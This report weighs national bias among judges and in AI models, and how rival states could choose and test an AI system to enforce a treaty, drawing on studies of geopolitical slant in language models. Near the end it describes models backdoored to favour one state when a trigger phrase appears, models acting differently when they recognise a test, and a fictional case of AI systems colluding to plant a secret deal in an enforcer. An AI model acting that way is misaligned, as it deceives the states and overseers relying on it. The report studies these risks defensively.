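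Defenders of the present system can argue that it is flexible. States removed the British and Russian judges through elections, without amending the Statute, and fixed seats would make such changes harder. The number of women on the bench will also rise from four in 2024 to six in 2027 without a quota. The court has a record number of pending cases, so the way states choose its judges has evidently not driven litigants away.

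Later events have given less support to Phillimore's argument for keeping the great powers on the bench. By 2024 the Soviet Union and Russia had appeared in nine contentious cases, always as the respondent, and China had appeared in none. Of the five permanent members, only the United Kingdom accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance, and it continued to do so during the nine years when it had no judge.

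## Tests of national slant in AI models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about international disputes differently depending on the developer's country, the language of the question and which countries are named. Some Chinese models favour China in a way that resembles national bias, but American models do not reliably favour the United States. Chinese and American models also share some leanings, which a panel with equal numbers of each would not cancel out.

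If states let an AI system judge or enforce an agreement between them, this "AI enforcer" would probably use a language model. A model has no nationality, so researchers treat its developer's country as the nearest equivalent. Models are easier to study than judges because a researcher can put the same case to a model hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time.

### The same questions for models from different countries

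In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V2.5 and Russia's YandexGPT 4 Lite. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its description was. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

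That comparison varies the developer and the language together, so it can't show how much each contributes. Describing a politician warmly is also very different from ruling in favor of the politician's country.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the two influences in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*. Their revised study covers five Chinese models (including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6 Plus), five American ones (including GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Europe's Mistral Small. They collected 19,712 answers in English and Mandarin on seven issues between the United States and China.

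Each question also had a reversed form. For example, one form proposed that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other proposed the opposite. If a model agrees with both, its answers cancel out. Mistral Small agreed with propositions more than any other model, yet its score was close to zero.

On a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American), the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American models +0.12. Every Chinese model scored below every American one. But the American models ranged from −0.28 to +0.52, so they did not lean toward the United States as strongly as the Chinese models leaned toward China. The study covered only five models from each country and used one proposition per issue. Zero on its scale is the midpoint between two political positions, and that midpoint need not match the law.

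Foreign-policy advice follows the model's nationality even less. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models what a state should do in 400 scenarios about matters such as escalation and alliances, inserting different countries to produce 66,473 questions. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain, although only one of the seven, Qwen2 72B, was Chinese. It is unclear whom this favours, since a government may or may not welcome advice to use force, and Jensen and colleagues stress that their questions have no correct answers.

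The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built this test with the company Scale AI and later ran it on DeepSeek-V3. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* reports that the model tends towards escalation, as it says other Chinese models do. But two of the three most escalatory models in the original test, Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 and Llama 3.1 8B, were American.

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4). The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were still fairly low. V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek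 AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

NIST's announcement includes no matching count of misleading American narratives, so its result cannot show that American models are neutral. The announcement also quotes the US Commerce Secretary on "American vs. adversary AI" and the dangers of relying on foreign systems. A state choosing between an American and a Chinese model would have good reason to want a test by someone else.

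*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found no national divide between ten Chinese and ten American models. It compared their answers to two questionnaires about morals and values with those of thousands of people in both countries, and all twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to play a Chinese person, made only a slight difference. This is compatible with the results of Guey and colleagues, because a model can give typical American answers about fairness or family and still favor China's position on Taiwan.

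### One model in several languages

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) ran an early test of whether a model's answers depend on the language of the question. For *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, they assembled questions about 251 disputed territories in the languages of the states that claim them, 49 languages in all. In many cases, a model's answer changed with the language. They note that a multilingual person would probably give the same answer in each language.

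Guey and colleagues found that all eleven models, including the American ones, moved towards China by an average of 0.84 points when the questions were in Mandarin. That is almost as large as the gap between American and Chinese models. Portuguese, which is neither country's language, moved the answers by only 0.12 points, so most of the shift is specific to Mandarin.

A model's national slant can vary with the language of the prompt, and even with the script. According to *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 gave anti-American answers about half as often in Traditional Chinese characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, as in the mainland's Simplified characters, and almost never gave them in English. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) found that another Chinese model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist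 Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, however, Ko (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that the main Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese. DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions in Chinese and one of ten in English. Ko suspects that developers deliberately aim Chinese official narratives at foreign readers. Ten questions are too few to support a claim about motive, and whether an answer passes depends on the benchmark's own position in the dispute.

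Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, also found mixed effects. Five of their seven chat models became more favourable to China when questioned in Chinese and two became less so, a split that chance could easily produce. Their models were smaller and older than those Guey and colleagues tested, which may explain the difference. The French model, Mistral 7B, disfavoured France when questioned in English but favoured it in French.

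### Exchanging the countries' names

The most direct test of national bias is a swap test, in which a researcher gives a model the same dispute twice with the states' names exchanged. Suppose a model reads that State A's navy seized a fishing boat from State B, and it finds A in breach. When the names change places, an even-handed model should find B in breach. Over many runs, the slant can be written as a subtraction:

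slant towards A = (share of runs that clear A when A is accused) − (share that clear B when B is accused)

If the model clears country A in 70% of runs and country B in 50%, the slant is 20 percentage points. The strength of the case cannot explain the gap because the facts are identical. Such matched pairs of cases are rare at the ICJ.

The test closest to a legal dispute is *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), which used 61 hypothetical scenarios involving genocide, aggression, war crimes and other violations. Seven downloadable models, including GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-4-31B, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity and argue for each side. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared 5,600 pairs of answers and scored each pair from 0 to 15 for how unevenly it treated the two countries.

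Two long answers always differ a little, so a score above zero does not prove bias. For comparison, Abboud and colleagues also used fictional countries and real ones with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models answered more unevenly when the countries were in conflict or political tension. The increase ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

These scores measure how differently a model treats two countries, regardless of which it favours. The two largest Qwen models scored 1.63 and 2.43 points higher in scenarios involving China than in their other scenarios about countries in conflict or tension. No other model scored more than 0.55 points higher. This suggests that the developer's country matters, though the scores alone do not show that the models favoured China.

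Much of the unevenness in Qwen3.5-122B came from rejecting a scenario's premise for one country but not for the other, which it did in 22.3% of pairs about countries in conflict or tension. Without such pairs, its score falls from 4.96 to 3.27. A judge with this bias would be ready to believe an accusation against one state but not the same accusation against another, which is a bias about facts rather than law. Telling the model to accept the premise reduced the problem.

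Bladon and Bent asked simpler questions. They gave models 79 short scenarios, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, and kept only the 31 scenarios in which the answer usually switched to the other country when the question was reversed. They reported results in log-odds, where 0 means no preference and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Qwen 2.5 7B scored +2.91 for China, or odds of about 18 to 1.

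That figure is for choices made immediately, without reasoning. When Bladon and Bent let the same model explain itself in a sentence or two before choosing, its preference for China fell to +0.84, while some other models' preferences grew stronger. A slant measured without reasoning may therefore poorly predict the slant of a system that has to give reasons.

Using invented country names did not remove the slant either. Among eight fictional countries, Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland, which sounds English. Anyone hiding the parties' identities from a model would need names that give no hint of where the parties are.

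*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nationality affects whom AI models help. It gave twelve American and twelve Chinese models requests to gain power or take it from someone else, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the person affected. For requests to reduce someone else's power, the odds of a refusal were 17% lower when a user on the Chinese side targeted the American side than when the sides were reversed. The effect was small, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points.

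Martorell and colleagues found that American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction, although the researchers had expected each model's bias to follow its developer's country. Swapping two neutral countries produced no bias. The test is limited evidence about judging because an assistant deciding whether to help one person is not weighing two parties' arguments, and because the researchers switched off the models' reasoning.

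None of these studies gives a model the written arguments from a real legal dispute between states. Li and colleagues used real territorial disputes, but only asked models who owns the land. A swap test on an ICJ case would be hard to run, because a model may have read the judgment in training and the facts may not make sense once the countries are swapped. In the whaling case, for example, Japan would be suing Australia over Australian whaling, which a reader would notice at once. Abboud and colleagues set their scenarios in the future so that they could not match real events. This makes the comparison cleaner but does not show how models would handle a long and contested record.

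### Where a slant can enter

To build a language model, developers first train a base model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then post-train it to behave as an assistant, using example answers, people's ratings of its answers and written rules about what it should do. A national slant can enter through the text, the raters or the rules, and a legal duty on the developer can affect all three.

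Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, conclude from six studies that governments' control of the media already influences models through their training data. They first looked for state-coordinated media in public training collections, then ran training experiments and tested commercial models. The experiments change the training text itself, so they provide stronger evidence than a comparison of languages, which only shows a pattern that the text could explain. A government can influence a foreign model this way without any legal power over its developer.

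Bladon and Bent reach a different conclusion. They compared seven base models with the post-trained versions from the same developers and found that six of the base models were close to neutral about China, and that the preferences appeared after post-training. The table gives the results for the four Chinese developers in log-odds, where positive numbers favour China.

| Model and developer | Base model | After post-training |
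|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring it. GLM's base model behaved so oddly that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some post-training. The three Western models all moved away from China, so six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's location. Seven coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven 12.5% of the time.

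Moving away from China is also weak evidence of loyalty to one's own country. In English, post-trained Mistral disfavoured France as well as China.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A base model may have absorbed a slant that a forced choice between two letters does not reveal, and post-training may make it visible. Bladon and Bent accept that they cannot rule this out. They also cannot tell which part of post-training is responsible, because developers do not publish enough detail to separate the effect of the raters from that of the written rules, or a deliberate policy from a side effect of making the model more helpful.

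Written instructions have some effect. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, its preference for China fell by 56% on one form of the question and by 36% on the other, but a sizeable preference remained. They tested a single sentence added after training, so the result provides little evidence about the rules that developers use during training.

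Chinese law requires AI services to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before public launch, and 611 had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked Chinese and Western models 145 political questions. CEIAS reports that the Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60% of the time and the Western models at most 3%.

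Pan and Xu found that the gap narrowed on less sensitive questions. General differences in technology or markets should affect ordinary questions too, so the narrowing points to censorship. It doesn't show how a developer complied, because filtering the training text, instructing the raters or blocking certain answers could each produce the same refusal. The method matters to anyone adapting a Chinese model, because a filter around the model is easier to remove than behavior learned in training. MPF's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance from them.

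### Panels of models

A panel of models from different countries is the counterpart to a bench with a judge from each side. As with party judges, opposing slants cancel only if they are about equally strong. The results of Guey and colleagues suggest that the slants of American and Chinese models often differ in strength. The last column of this table, calculated for this report, gives the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Positive numbers indicate a pro-American slant and negative numbers a pro-China slant.

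| Issue | American models | Chinese models | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | +0.07 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | −0.40 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | −0.40 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | +0.45 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | −0.58 |
| Dollar dominance and BRICS | −1.02 | −1.16 | −1.09 |

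The two groups' leans almost cancel on Taiwan, where the groups disagree most. On the dominance of the dollar, both lean towards China's position, so a balanced panel would not remove the lean. The scale does not measure whether this shared lean is a bias or the better answer.

In another example, Martorell and colleagues tested 24 models, half from each of the two countries, and found that on average they still leaned against the American side when it stood to lose power. Individual models also refused far more often in some languages than in others, but the languages varied from model to model, so these differences largely cancelled out on average. A panel can therefore help offset quirks that differ between models, but not a lean that most of them share.

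The same applies to ordinary mistakes. If three models are each wrong in 20% of cases and err independently, a majority of them will be wrong in 10.4%. If they are always wrong on the same cases, the majority will also be wrong in 20%, so the panel will be no more accurate than a single model.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public set of test results and 71 on another, and found that two models often chose the same wrong answer, particularly if they shared characteristics such as a developer. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known link, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so a panel made up of the best model from each country may be less independent than a panel of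 weaker ones.

Some agreement among models is harmless. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On one question they all chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. In some of these cases the test was at fault. A dispute between states has no answer key, so nobody could easily tell whether a unanimous panel of models was right or had made a shared mistake.

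There is little direct evidence on how panels of models perform as judges. Martorell and colleagues compared several models with human annotators at identifying refusals in 60 transcripts. A single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did better than majority votes among five others. Abboud and colleagues had GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, rescore the answers that Claude Opus 4.5 had marked. GLM's scores showed more unevenness than Claude's in every model but ranked the seven models in nearly the same order, and hiding the countries' names barely changed Claude's scores. Both studies checked how models mark answers, which is simpler than deciding who broke a treaty. None of these studies has put a mixed panel of American and Chinese models through a swap test and counted its verdicts.

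## What an AI enforcer trained mainly in one country could borrow

Suppose two states sign a treaty and agree to let an AI system judge whether each is complying. If companies in State A built the system and did most of its training, State B is in much the same position as a litigant at the ICJ that faces a judge from the opposing state and has none of its own.

State B could ask for any of the remedies that courts use, but most work less well for AI. Few countries have a capable model to appoint, and models from different countries share many of the same leanings. If the enforcer is a single system, there are no other judges to balance it. But the two states can test a model on hundreds of disputes before they appoint it, which no court can do with a judge. Testing can expose a general slant, though probably not a hidden instruction to favour one state in a particular situation.

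### What exists and what people have proposed

No state is known to have let an AI system judge its compliance with a treaty. The closest working example is in commercial arbitration, where the AAA-ICDR offers an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the AAA-ICDR trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, and its use is optional. The system summarizes the parties' briefs, and the parties comment on the summaries. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, a human arbitrator then revises the system's draft and makes the final award. The treaty on enforcing foreign awards requires them to be "made by arbitrators", so the human arbitrator's role should help if the losing party challenges the award on that ground in a foreign court.

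A treaty dispute between states is much harder because there are fewer past cases to draw on. States have filed only about a tenth as many cases in the ICJ's history as the number of awards the construction system draws on, and few of the ICJ cases are alike.

*Treaty-Following AI*, one of several proposals to give AI a role in relations between states, describes AI agents that carry out a state's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Each state would deploy its own agents, so there would be no common judge. If two states' agents read a clause differently, the states would still need someone to settle the matter, and the article discusses special rules of interpretation and adjudicatory bodies for this purpose.

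*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes something closer to a shared judge. The parties agree on a model, its exact instructions, what each party may submit and which answers the model may give. For example, a regulator and a business could have a model inspect the business's code and database access and answer only YES or NO to whether the business stores private data dangerously. The regulator would learn about a violation without seeing any trade secrets. States could use the same arrangement where a human inspection would expose military secrets.

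This depends on a model that keeps no memory of the case, a secure and verifiable flow of information, and the model's capability and trustworthiness. Shumailov and his co-authors think today's technology can provide each of these only in part, and that freedom from bias "remains a challenge".

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would instead build the third party into AI chips, using an open-source design that every state could audit. This suits rules where a chip can measure compliance, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model, but it would not help decide whether a state had consulted its neighbour in good faith.

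*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post, suggests that an AI system with control of weapons could hold rival states to their agreements, much as a government holds citizens to their contracts. A state that loses at the ICJ still decides whether to comply. An AI that enforced its own verdicts would remove that choice, so a national bias would do more damage.

Current diplomacy is far from any of this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that binding AI agreements "with real teeth" between the United States and China are probably impossible for now. It expects each country to reduce risks separately, for its own security.

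### Building the system together

Rival states could try to avoid the problem by building the enforcer jointly. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two countries to back a single leading laboratory. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that rival states' AI systems could train a successor together, or that the states could share custody of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

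Joint ownership does not by itself settle whose interests the system serves. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations, "allies or adversaries", that may build one machine to act for both. If they can't agree on how it should behave, each will build its own. He looks for policies that nobody could change to benefit one nation without hurting the other, and assumes that the nations know each other's beliefs. If those beliefs differ, he proves, the machine's priorities must shift over time:

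new weight on a nation's interests ∝ old weight × probability which that nation had given to what the machine then observed

Suppose the AI enforcer starts by weighting the two nations equally. One thought there was an 80% chance that satellites would find a hidden facility, and the other thought 20%. If the satellites find it, the weights become 80 to 20. Both nations would have accepted this rule in advance because each expected to be right. But *TASRA* (2023), a survey of risks from AI, compares this kind of arrangement to a bet that looks good to both sides although only one can really expect to gain, and calls the result somewhat unfair to the loser.

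Critch's machine is therefore a poor model for a judge. It is meant to advance two nations' interests efficiently, and it may treat them unequally even if they had equal shares in building it. A judge should apply the treaty the same way regardless of which nation predicted events better.

Sabotage is a more immediate obstacle. *If you can't trust then verify* describes two sides that each trust their domestic chips but fear that the other's spy agency would slip something into a shared design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade an agreement. A state with that much at stake could also try to corrupt the system that judges it.

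The builders may also have interests of their own. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario, three rival AI systems design another, Consensus-1, to enforce an arms control treaty, and build in a secret deal to divide outer space among themselves. The story illustrates why states should be reluctant to let their existing AI systems train the enforcer without supervision, though it is not evidence that such a deal would happen.

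### Keeping out the parties' own models

If the states cannot build a trustworthy system together, they can fall back on the rules courts use to choose judges, each of which depends on an assumption about bias.

| Remedy | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the parties' own judges | WTO panels | Outsiders are neutral and able enough |
| Let the other side add a judge | The ICJ's judge ad hoc | The two biases are opposite and about equal |
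| Represent several countries | Article 9 of the ICJ Statute | Different groups' leanings offset one another |
| Allow one seat per country | Article 3 of the ICJ Statute | Compatriots vote more alike than other judges do |
| Publish votes and reasons | The ICJ and the ECtHR | Publicity restrains bias or at least exposes it |

The voting record gives good support for exclusion, since ICJ party judges support their own side about 90% of the time. The evidence that nonparty judges are neutral is weaker. Posner and de Figueiredo found that they favoured states about as rich as their own, although Ma and Guo did not find this in newer cases.

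A developer's country predicts an AI model's bias less reliably than a judge's nationality predicts the judge's. American models do not consistently favour the United States, so excluding them all would remove some fairly even-handed systems. A company in a neutral country may also have built its product on an American or Chinese base model, so an exclusion rule would have to trace the base model's origin instead of the company's location.

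Excluding the strongest models can also hurt the state that the rule is meant to protect. Suppose, using invented figures, that State A's model reaches the right verdict in 95% of the disputes that A deserves to win and 85% of those that State B deserves to win, while a weaker model from a neutral country is right 80% of the time for either side. B would win more of the cases it deserves to win under A's biased model than under the neutral one. B could still object that A would win 15% of the cases it deserves to lose, compared with 5% for B, and governments may care more about that difference than about accuracy.

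### Letting the other side add a model

State B could instead ask to add its own model, with an equal vote and equal access to the evidence. Two models can deadlock, so they would need a third member or a human with a casting vote.

The votes of the two sides' judges usually cancel out at the ICJ, but the biases of existing models are less evenly matched. In tests on disputes between the United States and China, the Chinese models' average lean towards China was about six times the American models' average lean towards the United States.

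Adding a second national model can increase the overall bias if that model is more biased than the first. In another invented example, State A's model alone would decide 60% of evenly balanced disputes for A. State B adds a model that votes for B 90% of the time, and a neutral third member votes for each side half the time. If all three vote independently, A wins only 35% of these disputes. That is 15 points from an even split, compared with 10 points when A's model decided alone.

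State A could restore the balance by retraining its model to be just as partisan. Governments can't do this to a judge ad hoc, who, unlike a model, has a reputation and a later career to protect. If the rules let each state appoint any model it likes, both sides will probably appoint models that always vote for them, and the third member will decide every case.

Hiding who made the appointment, which Puig considers promising for arbitrators, would not remove the bias of a model that a state has trained to favour that state. The model can favour the state without being told who appointed it.

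A state without a capable model could appoint a foreign one, just as states often appoint foreigners as judges ad hoc. A foreign model is a riskier choice than a foreign judge if its developer can alter it or cut off access during the case. The state would be safer with a model whose weights it could download and keep, although it would still need computers to run the model and the expertise to adapt it.

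Equal access matters as much as an equal vote. If State A owns the data centre, its engineers might be able to read the other model's work, slow it down or change what it receives. Equal access would mean giving both models the same files and computing power, on a host that both states trust. Shumailov and his co-authors suggest a neutral host whose hardware lets the parties check which model is running, but they note that nobody has yet set a standard for who the host should be.

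A judge ad hoc offers some benefits that do not require a vote. Phillimore and Root wanted someone on the bench who would understand each state's case. The construction system has a simpler safeguard, which is to let parties correct its summaries. Before any verdict, State B could point out that the model had misread a document, even without a model of its own on the panel.

### A panel from several countries

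A panel of models from many countries would resemble the ICJ's elected bench. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares international security agreements, finds that their governing bodies try to balance power by geography and geopolitical importance. States would probably want to fill an AI panel the same way.

The case for mixing nationalities is weak even in courts, since nobody has shown that a representative bench produces fairer results. Mixing also offsets only the leanings that differ between members, and Chinese and American models share several. Adding a Brazilian or French model trained on much the same text might not change the verdict.

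If the candidates are AI models, the states could give them all the same test disputes and choose accurate ones that make different mistakes. This would serve the purpose of Article 9 more directly than dividing seats by region. But it would be harder to negotiate, because a government can more easily explain to its public why it wants a seat for its region than why it wants one for an unusual pattern of errors.

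### One seat for each underlying model

The ICJ's ban on two elected judges from the same state depends on an assumption that researchers have hardly tested. The rule may still be worth having because it stops a few large states from taking most of the seats.

The equivalent rule for AI has a much firmer basis if it applies to models. Ten copies of one model share every bias its training produced, so they effectively count as one judge however many seats they fill. If copies of the same model hold three of the five seats on a panel, that model will usually decide the case.

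Taking a majority vote among copies of the same model can magnify its slant. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may reach different verdicts on the same close dispute. If each run has a 55% chance of favouring State A, a majority vote among 101 runs favours A about 84% of the time, because the random variation averages out and the slant remains. A state that wants protection from a slanted model should therefore object to a majority vote among many copies of it.

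A limit of one seat per country would stop two American models with quite different training from serving together, but would allow an American model to serve with a Canadian adaptation of it. A limit of one seat per underlying model avoids both problems if developers disclose which model they started from. They may not, so the states should also compare the candidates' wrong answers. Near-identical mistakes would suggest that two models should have only one seat between them.

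### Publishing votes and reasons

The ICJ publishes each judge's vote, and judges still usually support their own country when it is a party to the case, so publicity alone does not remove national bias. Secrecy did not remove it from figure skating either. Publishing votes mainly lets outsiders measure bias, but it can also show a government which judges to punish. An AI model does not depend on reappointment, but its developer may have contracts with the government and could change the next version.

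Written reasons let the losing state check a verdict for errors of fact or law. They are less useful as evidence of why a model reached that verdict, because a model can argue plausibly for a conclusion that depended on a country's name. Judges can do this too, but with a model the states can change the name and see whether the verdict changes.

Publishing full reasons would also conflict with one of the main attractions of an AI enforcer, which is that it can be limited to answering YES or NO so that it doesn't leak military secrets. One compromise would be to publish the model's verdicts and reasons for invented disputes, which contain no secrets, and show its reasons for real disputes only to a few reviewers with security clearance.

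Opening up the model itself carries a different risk. Shumailov and his co-authors warn that anyone with a copy of an open model can search privately for inputs that mislead it, so a state could try thousands of versions of its argument until it found one that won. The states could reduce this risk by keeping the weights in joint custody, but then fewer outsiders could examine them.

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Ethical Review Committees and the Future of Responsible AI* describes a proposal for committees to scrutinize arbitral awards made with the help of AI. Their members would include computer scientists, experts in detecting bias and scholars of international law. Such a committee could also review an AI enforcer's verdicts, but the states would have to agree on its members, which would raise the question of national bias again.

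### Testing a judge before appointing it

A state can have a model decide the same case twice, with the parties' names exchanged the second time. The model must keep no memory between runs, which is why the test wouldn't work on a human judge. The state can also change the language of the file or the order of the arguments. If changing only details like these changes the verdict, the states could agree to discard the model's decision and have humans decide instead.

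They can also run a swap test before they appoint the model. The following sample-size example is an original calculation, not a published estimate. Lawyers write invented disputes between A and B, and choose at random which state plays which part in each one. A neutral model should then decide about 50% of them for A. To have an 80% chance of detecting a model that decides 55% for A, using the usual 5% threshold for a two-sided test, the states need:

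n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² ÷ (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780 disputes

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Posner and de Figueiredo had 76 cases from 58 years. At that rate, the ICJ would need nearly 600 years to hear 780. With 76 cases, the test would reliably detect bias only in judges who vote for the home state about 66% of the time or more. A judge who does so 90% of the time would be detectable after about a dozen cases, which is why researchers can be confident about party judges at the ICJ but not about smaller leanings.

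Running both versions of every dispute reduces how many disputes lawyers have to write. If the facts decide nine disputes in ten and the model favours A in the tenth regardless of the facts, A wins 55% of the verdicts, and about 80 disputes are enough. In the worst case, each verdict is random and independent, with a 55% chance of going to A, and about 390 disputes, or 780 verdicts, are needed.

The disputes have to be independent of one another. Running one dispute 780 times shows how the model handles that dispute, but not whether it leans towards A in general. Having another model write the disputes would be cheaper, but they might repeat a few scenarios or reflect that model's bias. Lawyers from each state could write half of the disputes and keep them secret until the test, so that nobody could train the model on them.

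Passing the test once is limited evidence that a model is unbiased. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting a 55% lean, a model with that lean still passes one time in five. If State A could submit five such models, and their results were independent, at least one would pass about two-thirds of the time. The treaty would have to limit resubmissions or require a larger test after each failure. It would also have to freeze the version that passed, because the result might not hold for an updated model.

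A swap test doesn't measure competence either. A model that decided every dispute by a fair coin toss would pass. A model that almost never found a breach would also pass, but it would help whichever state cheated more. Shumailov and his co-authors found similarly lopsided errors when they asked Gemini-1.5-Flash, now well out of date, to check solutions to a mathematical colouring puzzle. The solutions it approved were usually correct, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones. The states would therefore also need test disputes whose answers their lawyers had agreed on in advance.

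### What the tests can miss

Invented disputes are shorter and tidier than real ones, whose files may contain thousands of pages, forged documents, gaps and conflicting translations. A model could treat both states fairly in two-page scenarios and still rate one state's intelligence reports as more reliable than the other's in a real case. The states could make the tests longer and messier, but each dispute would take more work to write, so they would have fewer.

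The facts of a real dispute can also reveal who the parties are. Replacing the names in a dispute over chip factories in Taiwan would not hide China's part in it. A swap test works best on disputes that could involve any two states, but states may care most about disputes whose facts identify the parties.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a file about an invented border incident looks unlike a real one. State A could also deliberately train the model to be impartial except when a file mentions a particular treaty clause or contains a certain phrase. The model would then pass any number of test disputes that lack this trigger. The 780 disputes measure the model's average behaviour over the kinds of cases the lawyers thought of, and a saboteur would target only other kinds.

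Inspecting the model's weights would not settle the matter. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that weights alone do not reveal how a model will behave, and that someone could subtly sabotage a jointly trained successor. It argues that agreements need only enough verification to be better than the alternative. This is reasonable when the alternative is war, the case the post addresses. It is less persuasive for a trade or fishing treaty, where states can already use a human tribunal and may see no need to accept the risk.

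Testing is more useful if it continues after the model is appointed. The states could mix invented disputes in with real ones, making it harder for the model to tell them apart. They could also rerun each real case with changes that should not affect the verdict, and record how often it changes anyway. Neither practice is guaranteed to find a hidden trigger, but both would make relying on one riskier.

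### Delegates and voices

Critics of nationality balancing argue that it teaches judges to act as delegates. Dannenbaum's proposed "cosmopolitan" court would ignore nationality for this reason. The objection is stronger for AI because a state that receives a seat for "its" model can train that model to be a delegate, whereas a judge ad hoc swears to be impartial and may take the oath seriously. A panel of models would be safer if the states jointly approved every member, using the same tests for all, than if each state filled its own seat.

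Defenders of party-appointed judges can reply that states accept a court because they have a voice on it, not because they think it unbiased. If that is right, State B might reject an enforcer that passed every test but accept a worse one that it helped to choose. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, but states have kept the right to choose a judge ad hoc for a century, which is some evidence that it exists.

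Giving a country a voice can also go too far if it lets the country block action against itself. MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty on superintelligence gives control to a council of humans, initially from the United States and China, which acts by unanimous consensus. The council approves challenge inspections, so unless the treaty makes an exception, either country could block an inspection of itself.

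*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes that an international body concentrate most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure facilities, while states keep graduated means of stopping dangerous activity, including collective off-switches. A similar power to suspend an AI enforcer would protect State B from a biased one, but a state that was losing a case could also try to have the enforcer suspended. Requiring the agreement of several states that are not parties to the dispute would make this harder.

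State B could influence the process without having a model on the panel or a veto over the verdict. It could write half the test disputes, help draft the model's instructions, correct the summary of its own case and name some of the humans who review the result. These options don't require a state to have built a capable model, so they are open to the many states that never will.
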